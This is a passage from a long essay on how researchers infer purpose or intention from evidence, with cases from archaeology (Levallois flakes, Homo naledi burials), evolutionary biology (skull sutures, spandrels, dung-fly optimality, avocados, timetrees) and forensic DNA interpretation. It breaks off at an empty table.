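The Levallois technique looks like a better case for inferring a plan from a stone. The knapper first strikes flakes from around the edge of a core to give one face a gentle dome, then prepares a platform at one end and strikes it hard, which detaches a single large flake from the domed face. The earlier blows determine this flake's shape, so archaeologists have often called it predetermined. They also call it the preferential flake, because they assume it was the one the knapper wanted.

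Iain Davidson and William Noble warned in 1993 that archaeologists tend to assume the last product of a process was its purpose, and that this might be a mistake. A knapper could have wanted the flakes from around the edge of the core and taken the big final flake only because it was there. The core would then be left over from a series of ordinary blows and would reveal no plan.

Metin Eren and Stephen Lycett tested part of this in *Why Levallois?* (2012). They compared the size and shape of preferential flakes from modern Levallois knapping with those of the other flakes from the same work, including thickness at points across each flake. The preferential flakes formed a distinct group and varied significantly less than the by-products. If they had fallen within the ordinary range of the rest, there would have been little reason to think that anyone went to so much trouble to get them.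 Thickness made the most difference, because a preferential flake is relatively even in thickness across its surface. Eren and Lycett point out that this should make it durable and leave plenty of stone for resharpening.

The claim of a plan could have failed this test, so passing it counts in its favour. But the knapper in the experiment was trying to make Levallois flakes, so the experiment shows that the method yields a distinctive product, not that Neanderthals valued it. Evidence for that would have to come from what they did with the flakes. For example, if they carried preferential flakes away from where they made them and left the by-products behind, Davidson and Noble's alternative would be much less likely.

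The case for intention is still stronger here than for the scrapers. Resharpening can produce a convergent scraper that nobody intended, but it is harder to explain why knappers repeatedly shaped a dome and prepared a platform if they did not want the flake that these steps made possible.

### Did *Homo naledi* bury its dead?

A funeral belongs near the top of Hawkes's ladder, and the most disputed ancient case comes from Rising Star, a cave system in South Africa. In 2013 cavers there found the bones of *Homo naledi*, an extinct hominin with a brain about a third the size of ours. The bones from the Dinaledi chambers, about 30 metres underground, are roughly 241,000 to 335,000 years old. Live Science's *A 'landmark finding'* (2023) reported a claim by Lee Berger's team that *H. naledi* had buried its dead, a practice researchers had previously accepted only for modern humans and Neanderthals.

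Berger's team had earlier considered less surprising explanations. The hominins might have gone in and died there, or others might have dropped their bodies down the entrance shaft. *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* (2017) argues that a natural trap is unlikely because bones lay in two separate chambers. Other caves in the region that trapped hominins also contain the remains of large animals and sediment from the surface, both of which are almost entirely missing here.

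The final version of *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (Berger, Makhubela and colleagues, 2025) considers the natural explanations one at a time. Several parts of the skeletons, such as a hand and its wrist, were still joined, so sediment must have covered them before the flesh rotted. Some long bones stood nearly upright, which they could not have done on an open floor. No bone has carnivore tooth marks. The sediment contains sharp-edged lumps of mud that flowing water would have rounded or destroyed.

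Slumping sediment could also have buried bodies quickly, and sediment did slump in the steep chamber nearest the entrance. But the passages from there to the main chamber are about 7 metres long and less than 50 centimetres wide, and Berger and colleagues argue that a moving mass of mud and bodies would have blocked them.

The evidence for pits is less direct. In two places the excavators found dense concentrations of bone in sediment that otherwise held little or none. In the main chamber, a continuous layer of orange mud lies at about the depth of the deepest fossils. Under one of the concentrations this layer is badly broken, and pieces of it lie among and around the bones. In their response to the reviewers, Berger and colleagues concede that a pit is hard to recognise in such uniform sediment, and add that archaeologists accept many other ancient burials without evidence of a pit. In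 their assessment of *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, the journal's editors answer that a study has to rest on its own merits.

The first version of the study drew strong criticism in 2023. One group of specialists published the commentary "No scientific evidence that Homo naledi buried their dead and produced rock art", and another challenged the soil analysis. Berger objected, in Live Science's *No scientific evidence that ancient human relative buried dead and carved art*, that the dispute was about interpretation, not data. The team then rewrote the paper and redid the soil chemistry. One reviewer, who had wanted a reconstruction of how each body decayed and came apart, found the revised case convincing.

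Another reviewer did not, mainly because of uncertainty about how the hominins got in. A 2021 study by Robbins and colleagues, including Berger, suggested that before a huge block of rock fell, *H. naledi* could have entered through an opening in the roof of another chamber, walked down a sloping passage and climbed over a sill about 5 metres high. The team replies that access is not strictly relevant to whether anyone dug a grave. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene*, a companion paper, maintains that repeated surveys have found no easy alternative entrance. It also reports traces of fire in the chambers, which might explain how anyone could see there, but nobody has yet published a date for the traces.

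The team is right that an easy entrance would not explain a broken layer of mud, but it would make it more likely that some of the hominins walked in and died, and that other animals or later visitors disturbed the remains. The team argues by ruling out alternatives, so the strength of its argument depends on how complete its list of alternatives is. Co-author John Hawks overstated the reviewers' agreement when he wrote, in *Burials by Homo naledi* (2025), that all the reviews accept burial as a strong explanation, since the editors report that one reviewer considered the evidence incomplete.

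New evidence entered the dispute in June 2026. Xinhua's *South African study finds no male markers in ancient human fossils* (2026) describes an analysis of proteins in 23 teeth from at least 20 individuals. None contained a protein that comes from a gene on the Y chromosome, so every individual may have been female. Berger thinks the most likely explanation is that *H. naledi* treated its dead differently according to sex. Wits University's *Protein analysis of Homo naledi fossils finds zero male markers* (2026) calls the result a hint of the first known sex-specific burial site from a species other than ours.

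If males and females were equally likely to end up in the cave, the chance of getting 20 females would be about one in a million. That rules out luck, but *H. naledi* males might have lost the gene for the protein that marks a tooth as male, in which case every tooth would look female. The researchers consider this unlikely for a whole population, and finding the protein in a single tooth from another *H. naledi* site would be strong evidence against it. Even if all 20 were female, the group could have sorted its dead by sex without digging graves, or females might have used the cave more than males while they were alive. Killgrove (2026), in *'A weird result from an already weird hominin'*, reports that experts are unsure what to make of the finding.

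There is strong evidence that whole bodies reached these chambers and that sediment soon covered parts of them. The evidence that hominins put the bodies there is fairly good, and *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) treats deliberate disposal of the dead as supported. The further claim that hominins dug graves is a serious hypothesis, but not everyone who has examined it closely is convinced yet.

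Berger and colleagues now write "cultural burial" instead of "intentional burial", because they do not want to presume what *H. naledi* intended. This is more cautious than necessary, since anyone who repeatedly dug a hole, put a body in it and covered it presumably meant to cover the body. The sediment can't reveal the reason, which might have been grief, disgust at the smell or fear of attracting scavengers.

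### The least a maker needed

Cognitive archaeologists, who use objects to study ancient minds, often try to avoid questions about motive by asking what abilities it took to make an object. Currie and Killin call this a minimal-capacity inference. Their clearest example is a flute of mammoth ivory from Ice Age Germany. The maker had to saw a piece of tusk to length, split it, hollow out both halves and glue them together with an airtight seal. Replicas sound no better than flutes of bird bone, and their glue needs attention after half an hour of playing. Making such a flute almost certainly required patience, considerable skill and an interest in music.

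Currie and Killin also infer that ivory flutes may have signalled status, since people took so much trouble to make them without improving the sound. They call this a causal-association inference because it relies on a general link between social rank and objects that take a lot of work to make, rather than on anything the maker must have had. It needs support from other evidence, such as ornaments and grave goods.

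In the crumb model, a minimal-capacity inference assumes that an object had almost no chance of being made unless its maker had the ability in question. Finding a simpler way to make the object raises that chance. Suppose archaeologists believe that only a knapper with a mental picture of the finished tool could make a certain symmetrical shape, and that such knappers succeed half the time. If an experiment then shows that knappers without the picture produce the shape once in 50 attempts, a stone of that shape favours the mental picture by 25 to 1 but no longer proves it. The ratio is much lower if somebody picked the stone out from hundreds of less symmetrical ones.

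Handaxes are teardrop-shaped tools that hominins began making about 1.7 million years ago, and many are symmetrical. The musicologist Gary Tomlinson thinks their makers learned a standard series of gestures by copying and by trial and error, and that these gestures produced the symmetry without anyone planning it. Killin replies that the shape is too difficult to produce this way, and that the maker has to anticipate problems and correct them. He and Currie also cite a quarry at Isampur in India, where hominins struck large flakes from slabs weighing about 65 kilograms. Modern experiments suggest that this took two people, one to steady the slab and one to strike it.

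The archaeologist Mark Moore regards the usual account of stone tools as goal-directed designs as unwarranted, according to Griffith University's *Hominin cognitive evolution*. In experiments that Moore published with Yinika Perston in 2016, a knapper struck stones at points chosen at random, and some of the results resembled forms that archaeologists had taken as signs of design. These stones, like the flakes that monkeys produce by accident, show that an object's shape alone can be a poor guide to what its maker intended.

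Tools also show only the minimum mental ability their makers needed. People may do their most sophisticated thinking in songs, stories or knowledge of plants, none of which leaves stone behind. This makes it difficult to compare one period with another. Pain (2021), in *What Can the Lithic Record Tell Us*, distinguishes what a tool required from what a change in tools reveals. More demanding tools can appear without a new mental ability, although archaeologists often infer one. A larger population can preserve and combine more inventions, and a harsher environment can make better tools worth the effort. Living societies differ enormously in technology without differing in mental capacity, so earlier toolmakers may already have had the ability that later tools required.

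Pain's main example is Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge's 2004 argument that the Levallois technique required long-term working memory. This kind of memory lets a chess master recall a whole position on hearing the name of an opening, and return to it after an interruption. A Levallois knapper likewise has to keep track of a goal through many small corrections. It is reasonable to infer that Neanderthals had this expertise, but it doesn't follow that earlier hominins, who made simpler tools, lacked such memory.

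### When a claim of planning holds up

Haidle (2014), in *Building a bridge*, suggests asking whether simpler behaviour could have produced a similar result and whether each reconstructed step was necessary. She also compares how far apart a problem and its solution are. A sheep that wants grass lowers its head and eats, whereas a chimpanzee that wants termites first has to find or make a probe. Some chimpanzees collect two tools before setting off for a nest, one to open it and one to fish out the insects. Humans are not the only animals that plan in this way, so a claim about ancient planning has to specify how much planning was involved.

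In Haidle's more complex example, from about 300,000 years ago, hominins made stone tools, used them to fell small trees, stripped off the bark and branches, shaped the wood into spears and smoothed the surface. This probably took several days, and only then could they hunt horses. The early steps brought no food, so taking them without a later use in mind would have wasted a great deal of effort. Chance might produce one chipped stone that looks like a tool, but it is very unlikely to produce a long series of steps in the right order, on different materials, again and again.

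The distance that hominins carried stone is less reliable evidence of planning than it appears. Currie and Killin report that early makers of handaxes moved tools or stone up to 13 kilometres, and later ones up to 100, which looks like preparation for future needs. But in 2003 Jeffrey Brantingham simulated a forager who wandered at random, planned nothing, and picked up stone whenever there was room to carry more. The simulation produced distance patterns similar to those archaeologists had attributed to planning. To show planning, archaeologists would need evidence that hominins passed over good stone nearby, or prepared a tool at one place for a job they could do only at another.

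The Levallois flakes pass Haidle's test reasonably well, since the way the core was shaped makes most sense as preparation for a later blow. The convergent scrapers fail it, because repeated sharpening produces the same outline with no plan beyond restoring an edge. Even if the *H. naledi* burials are real, the minimum mental abilities they require under this test are modest. Digging a shallow hole and covering a body requires some foresight and probably some cooperation, but not a belief in an afterlife.

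## When does a good fit between form and use show what something is for?

It makes sense to ask what the maker of a scraper or a grave wanted. A heart, though, is for pumping blood only in the sense that natural selection favoured hearts that pumped well. Hearts also thump, and doctors can learn a lot by listening, but the thump is a side effect because no ancestor left more offspring by having a heart that was easy to hear.

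Few traits have a function as easy to infer as the heart's. Biologists can usually observe a trait's present form and use but have to infer its history, and most start from a close match between form and use. But a trait that arose for some other reason and later became useful can match its use as closely as one that was selected for it. A wing's close fit to flying therefore doesn't by itself show that selection for flight produced it, even though that seems the obvious explanation.

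### Darwin's skull sutures

A newborn baby's skull consists of separate plates of bone joined by flexible seams called sutures. During birth the plates can slide over one another, which helps a large head through a narrow passage. Naturalists of Charles Darwin's time admired this as a beautiful adaptation. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin agreed that the sutures help with birth and may even be indispensable. But he pointed out that young birds and reptiles have them too, and only have to get out of a broken egg. He concluded that the sutures came from "the laws of growth" and that mammals later took advantage of them.

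Darwin's argument wasn't entirely his own. In an undated manuscript note, *The open suture in the skull of human infants*, he works through the same reasoning and refers to a book by the anatomist Richard Owen. A second passage in the *Origin* credits Owen with the point about birds, and Darwin added reptiles to that passage in 1866, according to the comparison of editions at Darwin Online. The inference depends on looking at animals that have the form without the use. It doesn't require accepting natural selection, since Owen published his book in 1849, ten years before the *Origin*.

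In the crumb model's terms, mammals alone give a likelihood ratio close to 1, because their skulls would have open sutures whether selection had favoured sutures for easing birth or skulls simply grew that way. Birds and reptiles separate the two explanations. Easing birth gives no reason to expect sutures in an animal that hatches, but growth gives a reason to expect them in every young vertebrate with a bony skull, since the skull makes room for the expanding brain by forming bone at the sutures.

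Selection may well have favoured sutures because they allow growth, which would give them a different function from the one people first proposed. The comparison concerns only why sutures exist, so their width in human babies, or how late they close, could still result from selection for easier births.

### Adaptation and exaptation

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams urged his colleagues to be as strict as Darwin had been. He argued that adaptation is a demanding concept that biologists should use only when they need it. A flying fish that leaves the water must come back down or die, but gravity brings it down, so biologists don't need to propose an adaptation for falling. Williams also imagined a fox walking to a henhouse through fresh snow. Its feet pack the snow into a path, which makes the next trip easier. This benefits the fox, but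 its feet show no sign of design for packing snow, so packing snow is not their function.

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists had been using "adaptation" in two senses. Some, like Williams, meant a feature that selection built for its present role. Others, like Walter Bock, meant any feature that now helps an animal to survive and reproduce, whatever its origin. The skull sutures are an adaptation for birth only by Bock's definition. Gould and Vrba kept the word for Williams's sense and coined "exaptation" for a useful feature that selection did not build for its current role, whether it evolved for another use or for none. They reserved "function" for what an adaptation does, and called the useful work of an exaptation an "effect".

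A single structure can go through several such changes. In one account of the origin of birds, which Gould and Vrba use as an illustration without vouching for it, feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and only later proved useful for flight. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings to fish, spreading them over shallow water like an umbrella, which helps it see its prey. Its wings seem no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way, so they are an exaptation for shading water. The inherited habit of spreading them this way, however, is an adaptation for fishing.

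Some biologists preferred Bock's definition because researchers can watch a living animal and test what a feature does for it now, but may be unable to recover the feature's origin. Gould and Vrba replied that evolutionists are supposed to study that history, and that it is sometimes recoverable. For example, they said that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not first evolve for flight.

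In the 1990s, fossil hunters in China found *Sinosauropteryx*, a dinosaur with a reddish-brown striped tail. It was a relative of birds rather than a direct ancestor. It ran on two legs, and its simple, hair-like feathers could not have held it in the air. Along with similar finds, it makes flight a very poor explanation of the first feathers, but it does less to show what they were for. Warmth and display are both plausible. The stripes fit display, but they could be a later use of feathers that evolved for warmth.

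### Spandrels

Stephen Jay Gould had already made the best-known attack on careless claims about function in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which he published with the geneticist Richard Lewontin in 1979. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. They argued that these spaces are there because putting a dome on arches always creates them, and that the artists who filled them with mosaics made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

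They accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. They said a biologist with this habit divides an animal into separate traits and proposes a benefit for each. If the first proposal fails, the biologist tries another, and if they all fail, assumes that nobody has thought of the right one yet, so no observation could count against the general belief that selection shaped the trait. They compared the results to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which the elephant gets its trunk because a crocodile pulled its nose. A trait might instead have spread by drift, meaning chance changes in which variants are passed on, or be a by-product of how the body grows.

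The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that biologists can't do without this kind of reasoning. He compared it to reverse engineering, in which a company buys a rival's product, takes it apart and asks why each piece is there. The engineers assume the designers had reasons, and this assumption usually leads them to the right answer. Dennett also disputed the example of St Mark's. Builders know other ways to fill the corner under a dome, so the smooth triangular surfaces there were a choice, perhaps made because mosaics would look good on them.

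Elsewhere Dennett cites the Antikythera mechanism, a box of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Historians concluded that it was for calculating the positions of the sun, moon and planets, largely because it would have done this so well. This is a strong argument, since very few arrangements of gears would reproduce the movements of the sky. But historians no longer have to rely on it, because X-ray scans have revealed astronomical inscriptions on the device. These are evidence of its purpose even if historians made a mistake in working out the gears.

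Reverse engineering is much less reliable when a part may have no purpose. The point on a convergent scraper, for example, may only be what remained after repeated sharpening, but an engineer using this method would look for a job that needed it. In a manufactured product, nearly every part costs money, so a useless one is unlikely to stay. Natural selection also tends to remove parts that hinder survival or reproduction, but it works slowly and only on the variants that arise, and useless parts that do little harm can last for millions of years.

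Gould and Lewontin's complaint is about what biologists do after they have thought of a story. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* argues that a speculative account of the past can help break a tie between hypotheses by making new evidence relevant. Nobody would have examined early feathers for signs of insect-catching without first thinking that feathers might have been used for it. The story that feathers evolved for flight was also worth telling, since it implied that flightless feathered animals should not have come before flying ones, and fossils later contradicted this.

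Gould and Lewontin attacked adaptationism, but philosophers still disagree about what it claims. Some distinguish as many as seven varieties. Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that there is only one, the view that adaptation is the big question in evolutionary biology and natural selection is the big answer.

### Building an optimality model

An optimality model gives a numerical prediction in place of a story about what a trait is for. The modeller lists the options open to an animal, chooses a measure of success (the "currency"), and specifies the constraints, such as how long each action takes. The model then predicts which option would do best, and the modeller compares that prediction with what the animals do.

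A classic example comes from Geoffrey Parker's work on yellow dung flies in the 1970s. Females come to fresh cow pats to lay eggs, and males wait for them there. The longer a male mates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, because his sperm displaces that of earlier males. But each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. The table uses invented figures to show how this produces a best length of mating. The last two columns give a male's gain per hour, as a percentage of one female's eggs, if finding and then guarding a female takes him 150 or 400 minutes.

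| Length of mating | Eggs fertilised | Gain per hour, 150 minutes between matings | Gain per hour, 400 minutes between matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | 17.6 | 7.1 |
| 40 minutes | 82% | 25.9 | 11.2 |
| 60 minutes | 88% | 25.1 | 11.5 |

A male fly does best to leave after 40 minutes of mating when females are easy to find, and after 60 when they are scarce. In real flies, Parker found that a male needed about 156 minutes to find and guard a female. Given that time and the measured fertilisation curve, the best length of mating was 41 minutes, and the flies mated for about 36.

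The prediction is impressively close but five minutes too long, and how the modeller explains the difference matters a great deal. Perhaps mating also uses some of the male's energy. If the modeller is free to choose how much, they can pick the amount that brings the prediction down to exactly 36 minutes. If the flies had taken 25 minutes, a larger amount would have worked equally well. Adding a constraint in this way makes the model fit without making it any more likely to be true.

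The repair becomes credible if somebody measures the cost separately, or if the repaired model predicts something that nobody used to build it. The table includes one such prediction, that males should mate for longer where females are scarcer. Parker and Leigh Simmons later tested the real model on another pattern. Large males displace sperm faster and, as the model predicts, stop mating sooner.

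John Maynard Smith, who helped to develop optimality modelling, reviewed it in 1978 using the sex ratio, how mammals move and how animals search for food as examples. He thought Lewontin's most damaging criticism was that such models are hard to test. In 1990 he and Parker defended them on narrower grounds, arguing that an optimality model is a way to check whether biologists have understood the constraints on an animal, not to show that selection produces perfect results.

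This is a fair description of what Parker did with the flies, but if optimality is an assumption and only the constraints are under test, a failed prediction can never count against the assumption. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, therefore treat the general claim separately. Modellers who leave genetics out assume that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle when a trait matters enough. Biologists can find out whether it does only by looking across many traits and counting how often a model that includes only selection predicts them accurately. A model patched until it fits should not count as a success.

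### Asking what else would have produced the trait

Elliott Sober, who gave the example of the ball in the bowl, also argues that a hypothesis about function can be tested only against alternatives. A biologist has to compare how probable the trait would be if selection had favoured it for the proposed function with how probable it would be under drift or selection for something else. The hypothesis also has to make a definite prediction that is justified independently of the trait itself. If a biologist infers from a beak's shape that selection favoured exactly that shape, the match between the beak and the hypothesis doesn't test the hypothesis.

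Suppose lizards on a windy island have large toe pads, and a biologist thinks selection favoured the pads because they help the lizards hold on in storms. Suppose also that the chance of finding large pads is 90% if the biologist is right and 50% if pad size changed by random drift. Large pads on one island then favour selection by only 1.8 to 1. But if lizards colonised five windy islands separately and have large pads on all five, the probabilities are 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) and 0.5⁵ (about 0.03), a ratio of about 19 to 1.

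If all five populations descend from one ancestor that already had large pads, they may count as only one observation, and the ratio could be as low as 1.8.

Evidence against drift doesn't establish the function either. Perhaps the windy islands also have shiny-leaved shrubs, and large pads help the lizards climb them. If large pads are 90% likely on that hypothesis too, the five islands can't show which function is the right one, even if they are strong evidence against chance. The biologist would need a windy island without the shrubs, or a sheltered one with them. Birds and reptiles provided this kind of test for sutures.

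### The avocado

Turner discusses a case for which nobody has yet found an equally good comparison. An avocado has a very large stone inside rich, oily flesh. Fleshy fruits generally attract animals that swallow the seeds and drop them elsewhere, but few wild animals now living in Central America could swallow an avocado stone. In 1982 Daniel Janzen and Paul Martin proposed that such large fruits evolved to suit giant animals that later died out, such as ground sloths and gomphotheres (relatives of elephants).

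The proposal explains why the fruit fits its present surroundings poorly. González-Guarda, Loayza and colleagues (2025), in *Fossil evidence of proboscidean frugivory and its lasting impact*, say that it had lacked robust evidence from the period when the animals were alive. They use several methods to show that *Notiomastodon*, an extinct South American relative of elephants, ate fruit. This makes it more likely that such animals spread large seeds, but it doesn't show that avocados became large because of them.

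Tests on similar fruits have had mixed results. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* treats the idea as a possible just-so story and reviews experiments on the Osage orange, a large North American fruit that biologists often use as the standard example. Its seeds did not survive a horse's gut, and passing through an elephant made them less likely to sprout. Persimmon seeds, which biologists have explained in the same way, did sprout after passing through raccoons and coyotes. Living horses and elephants may be poor substitutes for extinct animals, but the results remove some of the support the hypothesis seemed to have.

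*Seed Dispersal Anachronisms* takes extinct dispersers seriously, but it points out that many living fruits have the features they do largely because their ancestors had them. Selection might also have favoured large seeds because they give seedlings food to live on in deep shade, rather than because of the animals that swallowed them.

Part of a modern avocado's size is also due to farmers, and that part is not evidence that giant sloths shaped the fruit. At El Gigante, a dry rock shelter in Honduras, avocado remains go back about 11,000 years. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use* finds that avocados were among the main tree crops there from the start, which is consistent with people having taken over as the chief dispersers when the giant animals died out. VanDerwarker, Thakar and colleagues (2025), in *Early evidence of avocado domestication from El Gigante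 Rockshelter, Honduras*, measured seeds and rinds from the site and concluded that people were already selecting larger fruits with thicker rinds about 7,500 years ago. Seeds continued to get bigger until a little over 2,000 years ago.

Wild avocado stones from before people arrived would show how much of the stone's size still needs explaining once human influence is ruled out. A stone in fossil dung would show that a giant animal ate the fruit, though not that selection enlarged the stone for that animal. The best test might be to compare related plants that lived with and without giant animals, as Owen and Darwin compared animals that are born live with those that hatch from eggs. Dry caves in the Americas have preserved sloth dung, so there is no good reason yet to think the question can't be settled, even if the damp forests where many wild avocados grow are a poor place to look for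 such evidence.

### One tree, many histories

A claim about function is a claim about history, and for many groups of organisms, living species are nearly all the evidence. Biologists can use those species' DNA to draw a timetree, a family tree with a date at each fork. For years they used timetrees to estimate how quickly species had formed and died out, and then to investigate why those rates had changed. Louca and Pennell, in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* (2020), proved that the tree alone can't determine those rates, because for any history of speciation and extinction, infinitely many others would have produced the same tree with the same probability.

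The proof covers a standard model in which all species alive at a given moment have the same speciation rate λ (how often each splits in two) and the same extinction rate μ (how often each dies out). Both rates may change over time. Time τ is measured backward from the present, and ρ is the fraction of living species that the tree includes.

The tree does fix a combination of these rates, called the pulled diversification rate:

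r_p = λ − μ + (1/λ) × dλ/dτ

The first two terms give the net rate at which the number of species grows. The last is the proportional change in the speciation rate going back in time, which is positive when speciation used to be faster and zero when it was constant. Any given tree is equally probable under two histories if they have the same r_p at all times and the same product of ρ and today's speciation rate. Louca and Pennell call such histories congruent.

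In the simplest example, each species splits on average once every million years, nothing ever dies out, and the tree includes every living species. Then λ = 1, μ = 0 and ρ = 1, so r_p is always 1. Now suppose that the extinction rate was really 0.5 throughout. To find a speciation history that gives the same trees, we keep r_p at 1 and today's speciation rate at 1, and solve the equation for λ:

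λ(τ) = 1.5 / (1 + 0.5 × e^(−1.5τ))

| Million years ago | Speciation rate λ | Extinction rate μ | (1/λ) × dλ/dτ | r_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the first history, diversity grows at a steady rate and no species goes extinct. In the second, species go extinct throughout, speciation has slowed by a third, and net growth has fallen from about 1 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and would still be 1 for a tree with a billion species.

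The two histories match because a tree of living species leaves out every branch that died. Old branches have had more time to die out than recent ones, so extinction makes branching appear to have sped up recently. A slowdown in speciation has the opposite effect. The second history includes both, and their effects cancel.

A third history has constant rates. In it, λ is always 1.5, μ is always 0.5 and the tree includes only two thirds of the living species, so r_p and ρλ are again both 1. Biologists already knew that, when rates are constant, they can work out only two of the three quantities λ, μ and ρ from a tree. A complete list of living species would rule out this third history, but not the second.

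Louca and Pennell show how much congruent histories can differ. In one set of four, the first has a mass extinction, the second has a temporary drop in speciation at about the same time but no mass extinction, the third has a mass extinction at a completely different date, and the fourth has a smooth decline in extinction. They also fitted a model to a real tree of 79,874 seed plant species, then built a congruent model that was equally complex but had the opposite trends. Researchers have used correlations between speciation or extinction rates and past temperatures to explain why groups flourished, so those correlations are also unreliable if they rest on such trees alone. Louca and Pennell say this casts doubt on some of their own earlier conclusions.

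The result concerns one kind of evidence, and the tree does determine one useful quantity, r_p. If r_p changed at some date, the rate of speciation, extinction or both must have changed too. *Fundamental Identifiability Limits in Molecular Epidemiology* extends the proof to family trees of viruses, where a fork is one person infecting another. Those trees also determine only certain combinations of rates.

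### Getting back to one answer

A model is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would reveal its unknowns. Rannala and Yang (2025), in *Reading tree leaves*, accept that the general model is not identifiable but explain that a restricted version is. If the rates must stay constant between jumps, different histories no longer produce the same trees.

The small example shows why this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose a biologist knows that the tree includes every living species and assumes that each rate has always been constant. This assumption rules out the gradual slowdown in the second history and leaves only λ = 1 and μ = 0. If the second history was the true one, the biologist will wrongly conclude that no species ever died out, and more data will only make the biologist more confident. Allowing the rates to jump doesn't help here, because a history without jumps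 still fits perfectly. Research on human goals involves the same trade-off, since assumptions about how people choose can produce a unique answer that behaviour alone does not.

Restrictions are reasonable when some evidence supports them. *Diversification of flowering plants in space and time* cites a reply to Louca and Pennell that recommends testing specific hypotheses, giving implausible rates a low prior probability and penalising complicated models. All three can narrow the choice. But Louca and Pennell had already found that the usual penalties for complexity generally don't solve the problem. The example shows why, since a penalty would favour the simple history whether or not it was true.

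Another option is to report only what the congruent histories have in common. *Habitat-specific temporal variation in the pace of fish diversification* does this for fish from different habitats. The researchers generated sets of alternative histories, discarded any that required a negative rate, and looked for trends that the rest shared. This loses some detail, but the conclusions depend less on one arbitrary choice of model. The researchers still had to decide which alternatives to generate.

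The remaining option is to find evidence that the tree doesn't contain. *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (2026) proves that all the rates can be recovered if the number of hidden births along each branch is also known. A hidden birth is a split in which one of the two lines left no descendant in the tree. In the small example, the first history has no hidden births and the second has many. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the rates, but using it requires a way to count events whose products have mostly vanished.

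A single fossil from an extinct branch would rule out the first history, in which nothing goes extinct. Choosing among the histories that include extinction requires an estimate of how the extinction rate changed over time. If biologists had that estimate and knew what fraction of living species the tree included, they could use Louca and Pennell's equation to narrow the possible histories to one. For many groups, the fossil record is too sparse and uneven to provide the estimate.

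## How do forensic investigators get from a scene to what someone meant to do?

A criminal court has to reach a verdict on a single event, whereas biologists can leave a question about function open until better fossils turn up. The verdict often depends on what the accused meant to do. Forensic scientists supply some of the evidence, and since the 1990s many of them have used a scheme that separates the questions they can help answer from those they should leave to the court.

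### Source, activity and offence

Roger Cook, Ian Evett and colleagues at the Forensic Science Service of England and Wales published the scheme in 1998 as the "hierarchy of propositions". A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Mr Smith broke the window". At the source level, propositions concern whose blood, hair or DNA this is. At the activity level, they concern what somebody did to leave it there, and at the offence level, whether somebody committed a crime.

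Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* how the level of the question depends on what people dispute. Suppose police find a large pool of fresh blood where a burglar got in, and the suspect says he has never been in the building. If the blood is his, little remains to explain, so the right question is about its source. Suppose instead that a stolen car hits a group of pedestrians, and two men admit to having been in it but each says the other was driving. Nobody doubts that both men left DNA in the car, so the useful evidence is whose DNA is on which airbag. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how DNA moves between people and surfaces.

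The hierarchy is rather like Hawkes's ladder, on which archaeologists rank questions from technique up to religion. But at the offence level the scientist often has nothing to add. DNA can't show whether sex was consensual or whether somebody planned a killing. Hicks and colleagues advise scientists to stay at the activity level in such cases, because they would be using no specialised knowledge at the offence level.

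Even at the lower levels, Hicks and colleagues want scientists to give the probability of their findings if a proposition is true, and leave the probability of the proposition to the court. In one case, the DNA in an athlete's urine sample differed from her own but shared many features with it. A scientist calculated that the result was about a billion times more likely if the urine came from her sister than if it came from an unrelated person, and reported a 99.9999999% probability that it was her sister's. The athlete had a half-sister but no sister. The likelihood ratio may have been correct, but the scientist drew a conclusion from it without using the prior probability.

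### DNA on a knife sheath

In November 2022, someone stabbed four University of Idaho students to death in a house in Moscow, Idaho. Police found a leather knife sheath on a bed beside one of the victims, with a single man's DNA on its snap. The DNA results were about 10²⁷ times more probable if the DNA came from Bryan Kohberger than if it came from an unrelated person. Kohberger pleaded guilty in July 2025, so no jury had to interpret that figure.

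Suppose, though, that Kohberger's lawyers had accepted the DNA as his and argued that he had shaken hands with whoever handled the sheath. The DNA would match him on either side's account, so the 10²⁷ would drop out of the calculation. The comparison would then depend on how probable this amount and quality of DNA would be under each account.

Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026), in *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, staged both a direct touch and a transfer by handshake. They put a measured amount of one person's DNA on an artificial hand and pressed the hand against the snap of a similar sheath. In other trials, that hand shook a second one carrying another person's DNA, and the second hand then pressed the snap. On average, the snap picked up 0.72 billionths of a gram of the first person's DNA after a direct touch, and 0.20 billionths after a handshake.

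The type of DNA profile was more informative than the amount of DNA. The Idaho sheath had yielded only one person's DNA, as did all ten of the researchers' samples from direct touches, but none of the ten from handshakes. Five of the handshake samples contained too little DNA to analyse, and the other five were mixtures in which the person who had touched the snap usually contributed more.

To turn these counts into probabilities, Alviar and colleagues added one to the count for each of five possible outcomes, so that no outcome would have a probability of zero. For direct touches, they counted only three of the ten profiles, although all ten fit their definition of a single-person profile. The table gives their figures and two alternatives.

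| Method of counting | Single profile if he touched the snap | Single profile if he only shook hands | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
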